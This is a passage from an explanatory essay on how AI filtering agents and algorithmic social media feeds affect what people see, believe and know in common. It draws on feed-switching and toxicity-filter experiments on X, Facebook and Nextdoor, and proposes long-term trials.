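Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. That is a small change for an individual, but a platform can produce it in millions of people. Switching the other way did not measurably change people's opinions.

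The likely reason is that the algorithm had influenced whom people chose to follow. Users who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and posts from accounts they follow also appear in the chronological feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks with the algorithm had a 60% larger share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who hadn't. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore find no effect, because the algorithm has already changed whom people follow.

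Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, and were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they accept that personality could still explain part of it. The results also come from one platform at one time, and mostly reflect changes among Republicans and independents.

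If the explanation about followed accounts is right, switching off a filtering agent may not return its user to what she read before. After two years with the agent, she will have subscribed to newsletters it recommended and forgotten writers it left out, so its past choices would still affect what she reads.

Hiding posts for their tone seems to narrow the range of subjects people see only slightly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues followed 742 people in a six-week trial on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that filtered users would have seen, which cut average toxicity by 73%. An overall measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day. The researchers used a language model to sort the content by subject and found that the mix had hardly changed.

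In the later trial, where the researchers could tell which side a hidden toxic political post favoured, it was usually the user's own, so the filter mainly removed ruder voices on her side rather than shielding her from opponents. Filtered users also became lonelier, by 0.34 standard deviations, although fewer people answered that question because the researchers added it partway through. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users had lost touch with what the people around them were arguing about.

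Filtering did not make users see the world as noticeably kinder. Their estimates of how common discrimination is, and of how much strangers give to charity, stayed about the same. They were also no more likely than other participants to say that their experience of social media had changed. That helps the experiment, because people who don't notice a filter can't adjust their answers to suit it. But it also suggests that someone who relies on an agent may not notice when what she sees changes.

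More targeted changes can affect how people feel about their opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, describes a browser extension that moved posts on X up or down the feed if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The researchers report that this altered affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not alter it, so a filter aimed at one kind of post may have effects that a general change of feed doesn't.

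*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways to rank feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The rankers could add, move or remove posts. The researchers conclude that such changes can reduce polarisation without lowering engagement on the platforms. Of the 17,095 users who installed the study's extension between July and September 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January.

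### Users' own choices narrow diets too

People's own choices about what to read, which a filtering agent replaces, aren't perfectly balanced. X's chronological feed reflects those choices because it contains only posts from accounts the user follows. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds were conservative. The algorithm raised that share to 9.3%, so it showed Democrats more from the other side than their own choices did. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share also rose slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%.

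By another measure, the algorithm made the mix of posts people saw worse. The table shows what share of the posts in each feed came from each kind of account.

| Kind of account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |

A Democrat who switched to the algorithmic feed would typically have seen more conservative opinion and less than half as much news. Whether this narrowed what she saw depends on whether we count opinions or sources. Anyone who claims that a filtering agent doesn't narrow what its users see should say which they are counting.

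There is only weak evidence for strong filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people little besides views they already hold. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations that found little sign of them. These findings count against the more alarming predictions, but they apply only partly to filtering agents. Platforms rank posts largely to keep people's attention, and a post from the other side can do that very well by making them angry. An agent that follows its user's instructions has no such reason to show her something she said she didn't want.

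Seeing a wider range of sources doesn't always make a reader better informed. A reader who can't tell which of twenty unfamiliar websites are honest may reasonably give more weight to those that fit what she already knows. If she has to read all twenty, she may trust none of them. An agent that removed fabricated stories would narrow her range of sources and probably improve her knowledge.

In Grüning and Katsaros's trials on Nextdoor, hiding offensive content barely changed how much people wrote. This gives little support to an argument that supporters of filtering sometimes make, that it brings more people into the conversation because those who dislike abuse will speak up once it is gone. When Instagram introduced automatic comment filtering, for example, its founder presented it partly as a way to help people express themselves freely.

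One advantage of an agent over a feed that learns from clicks is that its user can ask it for a wider range of material. Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents could look for gaps in what a person knows and show her material she wouldn't have sought out. A user could ask for one good article a week that contradicts her views, or for local news whatever else the agent hides. The request for local news could have helped Philipose, who lost touch with local elections when he gave up X's algorithmic feed.

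The agent could also solve the problem of the three weak items by keeping a running total of the evidence it drops. Once the dropped items about the bypass were together strong enough to change the reader's mind, it would show her all three. It would need to judge how strong each item was and whether the items were independent, which is harder than deciding whether a post is an insult. It would also need to know her opinions, and not everyone will want an agent to record them.

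Asking an agent for more varied information helps only the users who ask. Joshi expects that users will mostly have to choose between comfort and variety themselves, since companies have little incentive to offer variety and a government that required it could infringe freedom of speech. But people with the narrowest information diets may be the least likely to ask for variety, and a user who knows only one side of a question may not realise that she should ask for the other.

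### What nobody has tested

No published trial seems to have followed people for a year or more while an agent chose their news and messages. Zhang and colleagues' trial of MAP-V lasted seven days and measured mistakes, not knowledge. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that researchers have barely begun to study how relying on AI systems affects whole populations over long periods. They also caution that most studies record whether people say they use AI for advice, not whether they act on the advice without checking it.

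The feed experiments give indirect evidence on some of what such a trial would test. They show that software can change what real people see for weeks without their noticing, and that this can affect their opinions and moods. But the effects can also be small or absent, so there is good reason not to assume that every filter will damage its user's understanding.

But the people in those experiments still had other sources. When the browser extension hid toxic posts on three platforms, users spent 22% more time on other sites, mostly other social media, where it hid nothing. An agent that filters a person's mail, feeds and news would leave them fewer places to come across what it had removed. The experiments also gave everyone in a group the same rule, while an agent's rules reflect one person's dislikes and may become stricter over time. A seven-week average across thousands of people could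 easily hide a few who had come to see a very narrow range of information.

Most importantly, the experiments mainly measured opinions, feelings and time spent, not what people knew. A person can keep the same views on immigration for seven weeks while missing every report on a new immigration law. Guess and colleagues did measure political knowledge, and found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on it. But unlike a chronological feed, an agent can leave out a subject because its user dislikes it. To find out whether agents narrow what people know, researchers could give a filtering agent to half of a large group and quiz everyone each month on events that the agent had and hadn't shown.

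### Do people still share the same facts?

Narrow news diets could harm public life even if each person is content with her own. A town meeting about a bypass goes better if the people there have heard roughly the same news. Joshi fears that highly agreeable assistants could destroy the basis for any shared truth. Marchal and colleagues share that fear, but they also describe an opposite danger, that agents built on similar data with similar aims could lead everyone to see and miss the same things.

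Suppose five neighbours each have an agent that shows them 800 of the year's 1,000 local stories. The table compares agents that leave out different stories at random with agents that all leave out the same ones.

| | Stories all five neighbours saw | Stories nobody saw |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave out different stories | 328 | fewer than 1 |
| Agents leave out the same stories | 800 | 200 |

If the agents filter differently, the neighbours share far fewer facts, but nearly every story reaches someone who can tell the others. They share plenty of facts when the agents make the same choices, but then nobody on the street sees 200 of the stories. Real agents will fall in between, because people write different rules but many of their agents run on the same few models.

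There is some evidence that shared models make people more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved individuals' writing or ideas but made different people's work more similar. Those studies concern what people produce, not what they read. The two researchers don't think AI advice will inevitably have the same effect, because that depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how much the models adapt to each user.

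The evidence that feeds divide the public is mixed. Neither Meta's chronological feed nor X's algorithm measurably changed polarisation. But Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised. That result also casts doubt on the idea that people who see more of the same posts will get on better, since those who left Facebook presumably saw fewer of the posts their neighbours saw.

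Polarisation is a poor measure of shared knowledge. People who intensely dislike each other's parties can still agree that the hospital is closing. Friends who use different agents may each know about a closure the other has never heard of. A direct test would be to ask people in the same town the same factual questions before and after they start using filtering agents, and compare how many facts most of them knew each time.
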